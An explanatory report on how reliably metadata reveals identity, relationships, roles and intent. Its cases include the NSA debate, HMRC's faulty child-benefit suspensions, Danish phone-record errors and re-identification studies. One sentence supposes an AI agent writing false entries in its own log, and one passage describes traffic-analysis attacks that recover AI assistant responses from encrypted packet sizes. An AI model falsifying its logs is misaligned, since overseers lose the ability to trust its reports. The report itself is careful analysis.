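# How reliably behavioral metadata reveals intent: people under surveillance, users of AI services and AI agents

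## What metadata is and what a claim about intent asserts

Metadata is information about an activity that leaves out the activity's substance. For a phone call, it includes the two numbers, the time, the duration and sometimes the location of the handsets. The conversation is the content. Intelligence agencies, police forces and companies collect metadata because computers can search it easily and because encryption hides content but usually leaves metadata exposed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now keep similar records of what their users and systems do. People use such records to draw conclusions about who someone is, whom they deal with and what they are planning. People disagree about whether the records can support conclusions about plans.

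The dispute became public in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. President Obama responded that nobody was listening to people's calls. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, said that "metadata absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life." Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA* shows an April 2014 debate in which the law professor David Cole quoted Baker's remark to Michael Hayden, who had directed both agencies. Hayden agreed with Baker and added, "We kill people based on metadata." According to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), Hayden then said that the government did not use the domestic phone records that way. This qualification is about how the government used the records, so it doesn't contradict Baker's claim about how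 much metadata reveals.

In a passage that appears in Techdirt's *Michael Hayden Gleefully Admits*, Cole accepted that metadata gives an extremely detailed picture of a person's associations and interests, but wrote that content can be crucial to establishing a particular threat. The concession about content carries some weight because Cole wanted tighter limits on collection and so had good reason to stress how much metadata reveals. The two sides are closer than the slogans suggest, since both accept that metadata reveals associations. The open question is whether those associations show what a person means to do.

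### Metadata and content

The law has no settled definition of communications metadata. *Categorizing Uses of Communications Metadata* (Landau, 2020) shows how the term has expanded with the technology. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered the two phone numbers and the time and duration of a call. The NSA's later definition included subscriber and handset identifiers, and a proposed European regulation added the device's location. Landau uses the term for the non-content data within a communication, but warns that people can sometimes infer the content from it. This report uses it slightly more broadly, to mean the parties, time, place, duration, volume and sequence of any activity, including the activity of software.

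Suppose someone phones a garage at 9:05 to ask for a brake check and talks for four minutes. The phone numbers, time and duration are metadata, and the request is content. The same distinction applies to an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using outside tools and sometimes other agents. Its log might contain a call to a tool named "search_invoices" at 14:02, six messages exchanged with a second agent, and then a call to a tool named "payments". The tool names, timing and message count are metadata. The content is the instruction that started the job, the text of the six messages, and the amount and recipient of any payment.

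Someone watching the network from outside would usually have less information than the log contains. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) models what such an observer gets from each encrypted message as its sender, receiver, time, length and direction.

Metadata is harder to separate from content when an address indicates its purpose. Mayer and Mutchler (2014), in *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata*, studied phone logs from 546 volunteers. One of them had a long early-morning call with her sister, phoned the local Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks. Most people would guess the subject from these records alone. Dangol makes the same point about an agent that contacts a "payments" tool or a "contract-review" agent. The label indicates the kind of task, which the service's operator has advertised.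 But a label describes only the place contacted. People also phone a reproductive-health clinic about a routine test or a job vacancy, and an agent may call a "payments" tool only to check whether a refund has arrived.

The same item can also be content to one party and metadata to another. Landau borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which a caller in the days of manual switchboards asks the operator for "Pennsylvania 6-5000". The number is the content of the caller's request to the operator and metadata about the call that follows.

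The sizes and timings of encrypted traffic can also reveal its content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack on AI assistants that send their answers piece by piece. From the lengths of the encrypted pieces, the attackers reconstructed 27% of the responses and inferred the topic of 53%. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that an analyst can identify the task of a group of agents from their workflow, even after discarding all information about packet size and data volume. The term "metadata" therefore describes what someone collected, without setting a firm limit on what an analyst can learn from it.

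### Five claims of rising difficulty

Baker's "everything about somebody's life" bundles together claims that need quite different evidence. At least five are worth keeping apart:

1. This record belongs to this person.
2. These two people or systems are in contact.
3. This person has this role.
4. This person is doing this.
5. This person intends that.

The case of Participant D, another of Mayer and Mutchler's volunteers, can be followed through all five. Within three weeks, D contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop (a shop selling cannabis smoking equipment). Mayer and Mutchler list this among the patterns "highly indicative of sensitive activities or traits" but do not name the activity. The obvious guess is that D was setting up to grow cannabis.

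It is fairly safe to assume the records were D's, since the volunteers ran the study's app on their own phones. Police with a phone company's records would have to identify the number's subscriber and then work out who was holding the phone. The claim that D was in contact with a hydroponics dealer depends on the dealer's number being correctly listed. Mayer and Mutchler looked up 33,688 numbers in public directories and matched 6,107 of them (18%) to a name.

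D's role is less certain. D was probably a customer, since most people who phone shops are. That assumption comes from general knowledge rather than the call log, which would look much the same for a supplier or a job applicant. The calls would fit someone growing cannabis, but they would also fit someone who had recently moved house and grows tomatoes indoors.

Even if the guess about cannabis is right, D might have meant to sell the crop, smoke it or give it to a sick relative, and the four kinds of call would be the same in each case. Nobody knows which is correct, because Mayer and Mutchler decided that the matter was too sensitive to ask D about. They did use public sources to corroborate one volunteer's heart condition and another's ownership of a firearm. Those are facts about health and possessions, and knowing that someone owns a firearm does not establish what they intend to use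 it for.

Errors also accumulate from one claim to the next. If each of the five claims has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The 90% figure is only an illustration, and it is too high for the claim about intent.

### What it means to intend an outcome

An agent's intent is the outcome it acts to bring about. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) expresses this as a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had it not expected its action to affect that outcome.

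The formal version needs the actions open to the agent, the agent's own beliefs about what each would lead to, and a number (its utility) for how much the agent wants each result. Let *a* be the action the agent took and *a′* an alternative. Now imagine that the outcome *O* turns out as it would have under *a*, whichever action the agent takes. The agent acted in order to affect *O* if the alternative then becomes at least as good:

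EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)

EU stands for expected utility, the average utility weighted by the agent's beliefs. *O* may be a set of outcomes, but it must be the smallest set that satisfies the inequality, because otherwise by-products would count as intended.

In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were, so he intends Rufus's death and not Sibella's. The smallest-set rule matters when Louis wants both dead. If only one of them were going to die anyway, he would still have a reason to plant the bomb, so a test of one outcome at a time would absurdly find that he intended neither death. He would lose that reason only if both were going to die anyway,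 so the rule finds that he intends both deaths.

Whether someone intended a result can depend on which alternative the analyst compares their action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is no job. He intends only to impress her if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model.

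Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a more serious flaw in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The 2018 definition treats the best outcome the agent thinks possible as the intended one, even if the agent has no power over it. Consider a recommendation program that scores whenever its user keeps watching, and scores best when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The 2018 definition implies that the program intends the viewing only when the user is asleep, which is backwards. Ward and colleagues fix this by limiting intent to outcomes the agent believes it can bring about. With software, researchers can sometimes actually run the comparison by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent still acts.

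This is why intent is at the top of the list. A log records only what happened, but a claim about intent is also about what the person would have done if things had been different. Metadata can give only indirect evidence of that, for instance when circumstances change by themselves. If D found another source of cannabis and stopped phoning the hydroponics dealer, that would be some evidence of what the calls had been for.

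### Motive, knowledge and mistake

Motive is the reason an agent wants the outcome it intends. *Why Motive Matters* (Williams, Votruba and Eagle, 2025) gives the example of a stolen wallet. The prosecutor must prove that the thief meant to deprive the owner of it permanently. Whether the thief wanted the money for illegal drugs or lifesaving medicine is largely irrelevant to guilt, though it may affect the sentence.

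The boundary between motive and intention is not entirely clear. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) describes two rival views. One holds that a motive is a cause, such as compassion or greed, and the other that it is a further intention. Güver discusses an English case in which a mother gave her brain-injured son a lethal dose of heroin to end what she saw as his suffering. The court convicted her of murder because her purpose in injecting him was to kill him. Whether relieving his suffering was her motive or a further intention, she intended his death as the means to it. A claim about intent should therefore name the intended outcome, because "D intended to grow cannabis" and "D intended to sell cannabis" are different claims.

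A person can know that an action will cause something without intending it. Ward and colleagues imagine Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. English juries, however, may infer intent from a defendant's awareness that death or serious injury was virtually certain, as Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. A legal finding that someone "intended" a harm may therefore mean only that the person knew it was coming. The American Model Penal Code treats purpose and knowledge as separate levels of fault, both above recklessness and negligence.

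A person who is mistaken about the facts may do something they did not intend. Ashton recounts the case of Taaffe, who carried cannabis into Britain believing that it was currency and that importing currency was a crime. Importing currency was not a crime, and the court found Taaffe not guilty because it judged the case on the facts as Taaffe believed them to be. Taaffe's travel and phone records might well have matched those of a deliberate drug smuggler. In another case Ashton cites, a trial judge told the jury to decide intent from "what he did, what he said and all the circumstances of the case." Metadata covers some of what a person did and some of the circumstances, but not what they said.

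### How to count the errors

Measuring how often an inference is right requires ground truth, meaning facts established independently of the inference. Mayer and Mutchler had it for religion. They guessed that each volunteer belonged to the religion whose organizations the volunteer phoned most, compared the guesses with Facebook profiles, and were right for 11 of 15 people. The test covered only people who had phoned a religious organization, so it doesn't show how many believers the method would miss. Ground truth about intent is much harder to get, because a confession may be false and an arrest made in time prevents the act that would have shown what the person intended.

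The table gives invented counts for a system that examines 1,000 people for some property, such as membership of a smuggling ring.

| | Has the property | Lacks the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate:** the share of the population that has the property, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- **False positive rate:** the share of people without the property whom the system flags anyway, 49 of 980, or 5%.
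- **Miss rate:** the share of people with the property whom it fails to flag, 4 of 20, or 20%.
- **Precision:** the share of flagged people who really have the property, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. In this example, three out of four flagged people are not smugglers, though a 5% false positive rate can sound as if 95% of them must be. The false positive rate is the share of non-smugglers who are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged people who are smugglers. If the error rates stay the same, precision falls as the property gets rarer.

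Overall accuracy hides the problem. The system classifies 947 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 94.7%, but nearly all of those are innocent people it didn't flag. A system that flagged nobody would find no smugglers and still be 98% accurate, because 980 of the 1,000 people are innocent.

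## Checking that a record is accurate and belongs to the right person

Analysts can be wrong about whether a recorded event happened or about who was involved. An airline's passenger data may include someone who never boarded, and a phone company may correctly locate a phone that someone other than its owner was carrying. People have lost money or their liberty because of both kinds of mistake. The best-documented recent case comes from the British tax authority.

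### Travel records and child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but they don't have to reconfirm their eligibility until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, about using its travel records to find these families. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of what followed in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

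The records were mainly Advance Passenger Information, which airlines must send to the government before a flight. An entry shows that someone was due to travel, and it remains even if the passenger falls ill and stays at home. Records of border crossings would have been better evidence, but the UK does not collect them for departures, and the arrival records were not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office advised HMRC that the travel records were enough to start an enquiry but not to settle where someone lived.

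In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared from flight records to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employees' tax records, and removed another 527 who seemed to still have jobs in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence. It eventually found 2,245 ineligible, or 61% of the people it asked and 54% of the 4,183 matches it investigated.

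The national rollout began in August 2025 without the initial employment check. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, so temporary staff took their place. HMRC judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. According to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, HMRC had earlier assessed the risk of such errors as "remote" and "tolerable". The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of the planned 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. By the end of October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them.

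Some of these people had never made the recorded journey. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes a woman who didn't travel to a wedding in Norway because it was cancelled, and another who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. HMRC told a third woman that she had moved to Spain, but she had no passport, so a cancelled trip can't explain her case. The National Audit Office lists "incorrect or misattributed travel records" among the faults it found, so some entries probably belonged to other people.

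Other claimants had travelled and come home by a route that the records did not cover. The Home Office had searched only flight records, so anyone who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear to be still abroad. Families in Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin had the same problem, because crossing the land border left no record. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, reported that 744 (90%) of the 826 people investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible. Little of this problem had been visible in the pilot, which another HMRC official estimated had covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

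### Why the reported error rates kept changing

The National Audit Office found that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 9,010 of the 23,794 people (38%) as ineligible and 59% as eligible, with 3% of cases still open. By late July the ineligible share was 39%. Earlier reports had said that 63%, and then 71%, of the suspensions were wrong, and that only about 5% of the claimants were ineligible.

The 63% came from a written answer to Parliament. In *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2025) reported that, as of 30 November, 14,994 people had been confirmed eligible, 1,019 had been found to be claiming incorrectly and 7,781 enquiries were still open. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that the number confirmed eligible had risen to 17,048, or 71%, with 1,109 people found non-compliant and 5,600 enquiries open.

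The count of ineligible people was low because their cases took longer to complete. Parents living in the UK had good reason to reply quickly, while those who had emigrated often did not reply. By the end of December, HMRC had completed only 10% of the cases it would eventually find ineligible, but by the end of February it had completed 86%.

The eligible share later fell from 71% to about 60% because of a counting error. HMRC had included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter Marks sent in March. Timing can't explain the fall, since closing more cases could only add to the number confirmed eligible. The table compares the first figures with the corrected ones that Marks published in September.

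| Date | Confirmed eligible, as first reported | Confirmed eligible, as corrected | Ineligible share of closed cases, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) | 8% |
| December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 (54%) | 8% |
| February 2026 | – | 13,700 (58%) | 41% |
| July 2026 | – | 14,400 (61%) | 39% |

In December, the closed cases alone would have suggested, even with the corrected figures, that 92% of the suspensions were mistakes. HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, with the employment check back at the beginning and ferry and rail journeys added. By late July, almost half of the first 650 closed cases involved ineligible claimants. But HMRC had opened nearly 4,100 cases, so that share could also change considerably.

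The drop from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout is also hard to interpret. Both figures measure precision, but HMRC decided the cases differently. After the complaints began, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the employment check it brought back was less strict than the pilot's. Some of the drop may reflect these more lenient decisions. The pilot made errors too, and The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants overturned around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal. Neither precision figure gives a miss rate, because a family that emigrated by ferry would not have appeared in the flight records.

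The Detail reported the 1,019 people as "found to be fraudulent", but HMRC had found only that they were not entitled to the money. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament that HMRC holds no breakdown of fraud and error for them. Some may have concealed a move abroad to keep the payments, while others may have forgotten to report it or not known that it mattered. HMRC also ends payments when people don't respond, so the group may include some who never opened the letter. Proving fraud would require evidence of what each person knew and intended, which travel records don't contain.

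### Faulty phone records in Denmark

HMRC's staff knew that their data had gaps, but Danish police spent years unknowingly using phone records that their own software had damaged. *The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) explains the fault. A central police unit converted files from phone companies to a common format and sent them to investigators. The conversion program had a time limit, such as an hour, and when it ran out, the program sometimes sent the file before the conversion had finished. Investigators then received a list of calls with rows missing and no warning.

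The software also showed phone towers in the wrong place on the map, usually by about 220 metres. EDRi's *Danish data retention* (2019) traces this to a period in 2016 when the program converted some coordinates twice. Other errors were in the phone companies' files. Some companies had moved towers without updating the recorded positions. When the newspaper *Politiken* compared the towers' listed addresses with their coordinates, it found one tower whose address and coordinates were more than 100 kilometres apart.

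A shift of 220 metres would rarely matter in court, because tower records locate a phone only roughly. A missing row could do more damage. If a suspect says she was across town during a burglary, and the call that would prove it is among the lost rows, she loses the support for her alibi and appears to be lying.

These faults persisted because nobody checked for them. Investigators assumed the files were complete. A single employee maintained the software, while the companies' data arrived in 100 different formats, with 30 ways of writing a date. After the problem became public in June 2019, the authorities began to review more than 10,000 cases dating back to 2010. The Director of Public Prosecutions banned phone data as evidence for two months, and about 30 people were released from pre-trial detention.

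By February 2020 prosecutors had reviewed 213 convictions. They thought that phone data might have influenced 38 of them, but found no relevant errors in those 38. A year later, according to JURIST's *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data* (2021), the Ministry of Justice said that 5,000 cases had been reviewed with "no basis for continuation". The faults were serious and went unnoticed for years, but these results do not show that any innocent person was imprisoned because of them.

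### A phone in someone else's hands

A record can also be accurate and still lead police to the wrong person. Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder* describes how police investigated the killing of Joseph Knight, who was shot by someone in a white Honda in Avondale, Arizona, just after midnight on 14 March 2018. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the devices in a given area at a given time. Google returned four accounts. One belonged to Jorge Molina, who owned a white Honda, and whoever was using the account had searched that night for "shooting in Avondale".

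In December police arrested Molina and told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene. But he had been at home with a friend. Her Uber arrived there at 12:08, she said goodbye to Molina at about 12:11, and the shooting happened two miles away at 12:12. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job. Prosecutors never charged him.

According to Molina's lawsuit, his stepfather had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still logged in to his accounts. ABC15's *Valley man suing Avondale police for false arrest* says instead that the device was someone else's phone that Molina had once logged in to. In both versions, Google correctly recorded that a device logged in to Molina's account was near the murder, but the police wrongly assumed that Molina was there with it.

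The police may have had reason to doubt their conclusion. The lawsuit alleges that Google's data had earlier placed Molina in Scottsdale at the moment his debit card was used at a Walmart across town. It also alleges that police knew his stepfather sometimes drove the Honda. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case* reports the police position that the location data, search history and other information together gave them probable cause.

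### Putting a name to an anonymous trace

Google's records came with an account name, but many datasets replace names with random codes. Researchers have tested how well these codes protect people's identities.

For *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. Whenever someone called or texted, the phone company logged the time and the antenna used. The researchers rounded the times to the hour, picked a few of a person's points at random (each an antenna and an hour), and counted how many people in the dataset shared them. Four points singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half.

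Blurring the data did little to make people harder to identify. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would still leave uniqueness at about 79% of its original level (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

The 95% figure measures how distinctive the traces are, not how often someone could name their owners. The researchers drew the four points from the same records they then searched, so the points were bound to match. Someone trying to identify a person would have to get the points from another source, perhaps dated photographs or a work diary, and might get one wrong. The person also might not be in the dataset.

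*Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, a 2022 paper by Ana-Maria Creţu, de Montjoye and colleagues, describes a harder test, using records that showed only who had contacted whom and when, without locations, for more than 40,000 phone users. The researchers trained a neural network to turn a person's contacts over a short period into a numerical profile, so that profiles of the same person were similar and profiles of different people were not. They then took a profile from one period and looked for its closest match among anonymous records from another.

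Using only the target's own calls and texts, the nearest match was the right person about 15% of the time. Adding the interactions of the target's contacts raised this to 52%, and it was still 24% after 20 weeks. A random guess would be right less than once in 40,000 attempts. These results are alarming for privacy, and language models have since added other ways to re-identify people. The phone-data results are less impressive for an investigator, because there is always a nearest match, and even in the best result it was the wrong person 48% of the time.

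Both studies also assumed that the records were accurate, so they tested only whether an analyst could find the right person. More data points make a match more certain, but they don't correct errors in the data. HMRC usually found the right person by matching names, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers, yet it still told people living in Britain that they had left. A Danish trace could likewise have pointed to the right phone but the wrong place.

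### What to ask about any record

An entry in the travel records was created when an airline sent passenger details before departure. A phone record is created when a handset connects to a tower. Phone companies log these connections to run their networks and bill their customers. The handset doesn't always use the nearest tower, and the record can narrow its position to a few hundred square metres in a town but only to several square kilometres in the countryside.

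Checking a record also means asking what it leaves out, and the same applies to any other record used as a check. HMRC's employment check cleared many people, but the PAYE system does not cover the self-employed, so a person's absence from it is weak evidence about whether they live in Britain. Sometimes a simple count exposes a gap. Since November 2018 the Danish unit has advised investigators to compare the number of lines in the phone company's original file with the number in the converted one. But some Danish companies had left calls made over Wi-Fi out of the data they supplied, and even a perfect conversion can't restore those.

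The last check is whether someone else could have produced the entry. Relatives share phones and cars, callers can fake their numbers, and an AI agent may write false entries in a log. A second record helps only if the same person could not have produced both. Molina's account and car seemed to confirm each other, but his stepfather had been using both. The friend's Uber receipt was better evidence because Molina's stepfather had no part in creating it.

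## Inferring relationships, personal traits and roles

An analyst who has accurate records and knows whose they are can infer things about the people in them. Researchers have tested such inferences on people whose partners, health or jobs they could find out by other means. Accuracy varies even between questions that sound almost the same. Metadata is good for identifying which of a person's contacts is their partner, but poor for determining whether the person has a partner at all.

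### What the Stanford phone study confirmed

The phone-log project that recruited Participant D grew to 823 volunteers. Mayer, Mutchler and their Stanford colleague John Mitchell published the full results in 2016 as *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*. The volunteers' logs covered 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts, according to *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016).

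To find out whom the volunteers were talking to, the researchers looked up 30,000 randomly chosen phone numbers on Facebook, Yelp and Google Places and found names for 32%. A $19.95 public-records service and 70 minutes of Google searches raised the share to 82%. The higher figure presumably comes from a smaller sample, because nobody could search for thousands of numbers by hand in 70 minutes. Both figures count any number that got a name, even if the name was wrong, and directories contain out-of-date entries.

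The project also drew conclusions about the volunteers themselves. The table shows which of these the researchers checked.

| Inference | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which contact was the volunteer's partner | Facebook relationship status | Right for 80% using calls, 76% using texts |
| The volunteer's religion | Facebook profile | Right for 11 of 15 |
| Participant B had a heart arrhythmia | Public sources | Confirmed |
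| Participant C owned a firearm | Public sources | Confirmed |
| Participant A had multiple sclerosis | None | Unknown |
| Participant D was growing cannabis | None | Unknown |
| Participant E had an abortion | None | Unknown |

The records in the two confirmed cases were unusually specific. B had long calls with cardiologists and made short calls to a hotline that receives readings from a home heart monitor. Few people other than patients have reason to call one. C made several calls to a shop specializing in AR semiautomatic rifles and talked at length with the customer service line of a company that makes them.

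A's records look as specific as B's, but they don't show whether A was the patient. A was in touch with several neurology practices, a specialty pharmacy and a hotline for a drug prescribed only for relapsing multiple sclerosis. Someone arranging treatment for a husband or a mother would make the same calls.

Two confirmations out of two do not give an accuracy rate. Mayer and Mutchler presented these five people because their call patterns were telling, and they could confirm only what public sources revealed. In their 2014 sample of 546 people, 7% (about 38) had called a business that sells or repairs firearms. Nobody checked how many of them owned a gun, so the study can't show how often it would be correct to infer gun ownership from such a call.

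Some of the claims also became stronger as other people repeated them. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) said C "likely owns" a semiautomatic rifle. Akpan reported that the analysis had accurately concluded that C bought an automatic rifle, a different weapon. The researchers had confirmed only that C owned a firearm. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Not so private metadata*, the host told Mayer, "You found at least one criminal," meaning D. Mayer thought the inference about D "pretty obvious" and the one about E "plausible", but both were still guesses.

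In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) quotes, the researchers call their dataset "small and unrepresentative" and suggest that future studies use better ground truth than Facebook. They also describe their techniques as rudimentary, so an agency with more data and better software could probably infer more.

### Finding a partner and detecting one

The partner figures in the table apply only to people who had a partner. In early results from *MetaPhone: Seeing Someone?* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013), the partner's number was the most called for over 60% of volunteers in a relationship and the most texted for over 70%. Telling whether a volunteer was in a relationship at all "proved tricky". Mayer and Mutchler trained a program that compared each person's calling patterns with those of the five most similar volunteers. It could recognize about six in ten of the people with partners while mislabeling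 relatively few single people. To recognize more than eight in ten, it had to mislabel a third of the single people.

*Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (Backstrom and Kleinberg, 2013) found the same gap in a much larger sample. Backstrom and Kleinberg took about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner, hid the partner's identity, and tried to recover it from the friendships among the user's friends. They did not need to know what anyone had written or how often people had been in touch.

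The obvious method, picking the friend who shares the most friends with the user, identified the user's partner only 24.7% of the time, because it tends to pick colleagues and classmates. Suppose Ana and her colleague Carl share ten friends from the office, who all know each other. Ana and her husband Ben share only four friends, two from the office and two from her family, so the method would pick Carl.

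Backstrom and Kleinberg's alternative, dispersion, counts the pairs of mutual friends who come from separate parts of the user's life. In the version that worked best, a pair counts if the two people are not friends and have no friend in common within the user's network, apart from the user and the candidate partner. Each of Ben's two office friends forms such a pair with each of the two relatives, so Ben's dispersion is 2 × 2 = 4. Carl's is 0, because all ten office friends know each other. Dispersion divided by the number of mutual friends identified the partner 48.0% of the time. Giving extra weight to mutual friends who themselves have high dispersion raised this to 50.6%.

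The table compares this refined measure with other ways of picking out a user's partner from their friends, including two based on recorded activity. Each figure is the share of users whose top-ranked friend was their partner.

| Method | All users | Married | In a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most mutual friends | 24.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
| Highest dispersion | 50.6% | 60.7% | 34.4% |
| Most photos together | 41.5% | 44.9% | 34.7% |
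| Most profile views | 30.1% | 21.0% | 44.1% |
| All features combined | 70.5% | 71.6% | 68.2% |

Random guessing would succeed at most 2% of the time, since every user in the sample had at least 50 friends. The best single clue depended on the kind of couple. People in newer relationships often looked at each other's profiles, while married people had already had time to meet each other's friends and relatives. A rule that works well on married couples can do much worse on others.

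When dispersion picked the wrong person, it often picked a relative. For married users, the top-ranked friend was the spouse or a family member about 76% of the time. Friends rank highly if they know people from several parts of the user's life, which may be as true of a sister as of a husband.

This also explains why dispersion is nearly useless for telling whether someone has a partner. In a separate sample of about 129,000 users that Backstrom and Kleinberg studied, guessing that everyone had a partner would have been right 59.8% of the time. Using the network raised that only to 61.6%. Age, gender, country and time on the site gave 67.9%, and adding the network to these raised accuracy to 68.3%. Single people also have well-connected sisters and old friends, so someone always ranks first even if the partner the analyst is looking for doesn't exist, just as there is always a nearest match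 in the anonymous phone data.

Another weakness of phone records as a measure of closeness is that people don't always call those they are closest to. *You Never Call, You Never Write* (2015) compares the call and text logs of 36 people with their own descriptions of their relationships. Frequent or long calls usually indicated a close relationship, but using the logs to separate close contacts from distant ones still produced many errors. A couple who live and work together may rarely phone each other. So a long history of calls is decent evidence of a close tie, but a lack of calls is much weaker evidence against one.

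### Personality from phone use

Researchers can look up who a person's partner is, but personality is a matter of degree. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) tried to predict scores on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Their 624 volunteers filled in a 300-item questionnaire and let an app log their phone use for 30 days. The app recorded calls, text lengths, locations, music, battery charging and which apps people opened, but not what anyone said or wrote. The researchers turned these logs into 1,821 measures, such as the number of calls at night. They trained models on some of the volunteers and tested them on others.

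The results are correlations between predicted and actual questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Of the five broad traits, the models predicted extraversion best, at 0.37, followed by conscientiousness at 0.31 and openness at 0.29. They could not predict agreeableness at all, with a correlation of 0.05. They also failed to predict emotional stability as a whole, but they did predict two of its narrower components. The best result for any narrow trait was 0.40, for sociableness.

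These figures are respectable by the standards of psychology, but only modestly useful for judging an individual. Suppose an analyst uses the extraversion model to guess whether someone is more extraverted than the median person. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.37 means the guess will be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Unsurprisingly, sociable people made more calls, especially at night. A less obvious clue was that people who unplugged their phones with the battery above 60% tended to score higher on love of order. Stachl and colleagues warn against generalizing individual clues beyond their sample, which was young (24 on average) and well educated. They also expect that more sensors, longer logs and the content of messages would improve the predictions. Even a perfect model of this kind would predict how people answer a questionnaire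 about themselves, which is different from predicting what they plan to do.

### Reading a role from a position in a network

A role is the function someone has in a group. Analysts often infer it from the person's position in a network that has a point for each person and a link between any two who have been in contact. Centrality measures describe how well placed each person is in that network.

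The simplest measure is degree centrality, the number of people someone has links to. Betweenness centrality measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. To calculate it for a person *v*, take every pair of other people, *s* and *t*, find the shortest chains of contacts that join them, and work out what fraction of those chains pass through *v*. The betweenness of *v* is the sum of these fractions:

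betweenness(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*,*t* through *v*) / σ(*s*,*t*)

Here σ(*s*,*t*) is the number of shortest chains between *s* and *t*. A pair with no chain between them adds nothing.

In a hypothetical group of seven people, A, B and C are all in contact with each other, and so are D, E and F. The seventh, G, is in contact only with A and D.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 9 |
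| A and D | 3 each | 8 each |
| B, C, E and F | 2 each | 0 each |

G lies on every path between the two triangles. There are three people on each side, so G's betweenness is 3 × 3 = 9. A scores 2 × 4 = 8 because B and C each need A to reach the four people outside their triangle, and D scores 8 for the same reason. G has the highest betweenness, although G's degree is no higher than B's.

G could be a leader who gives orders to two deputies, a courier who carries packages between two cells without knowing what is in them, or a taxi dispatcher whose firm A and D both happen to use. All three would produce the same seven points and eight links, so the pattern doesn't establish that G runs the group.

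More records would help the analyst recognize a dispatcher. If G were one, G's full call records would show hundreds of other callers with no connection to either triangle. The network looked suspicious partly because the analyst had left those callers out. In real phone data, businesses like dispatch services link large numbers of strangers, and Stanford News reports that about 25,000 people could be within two steps of a single suspect's phone.

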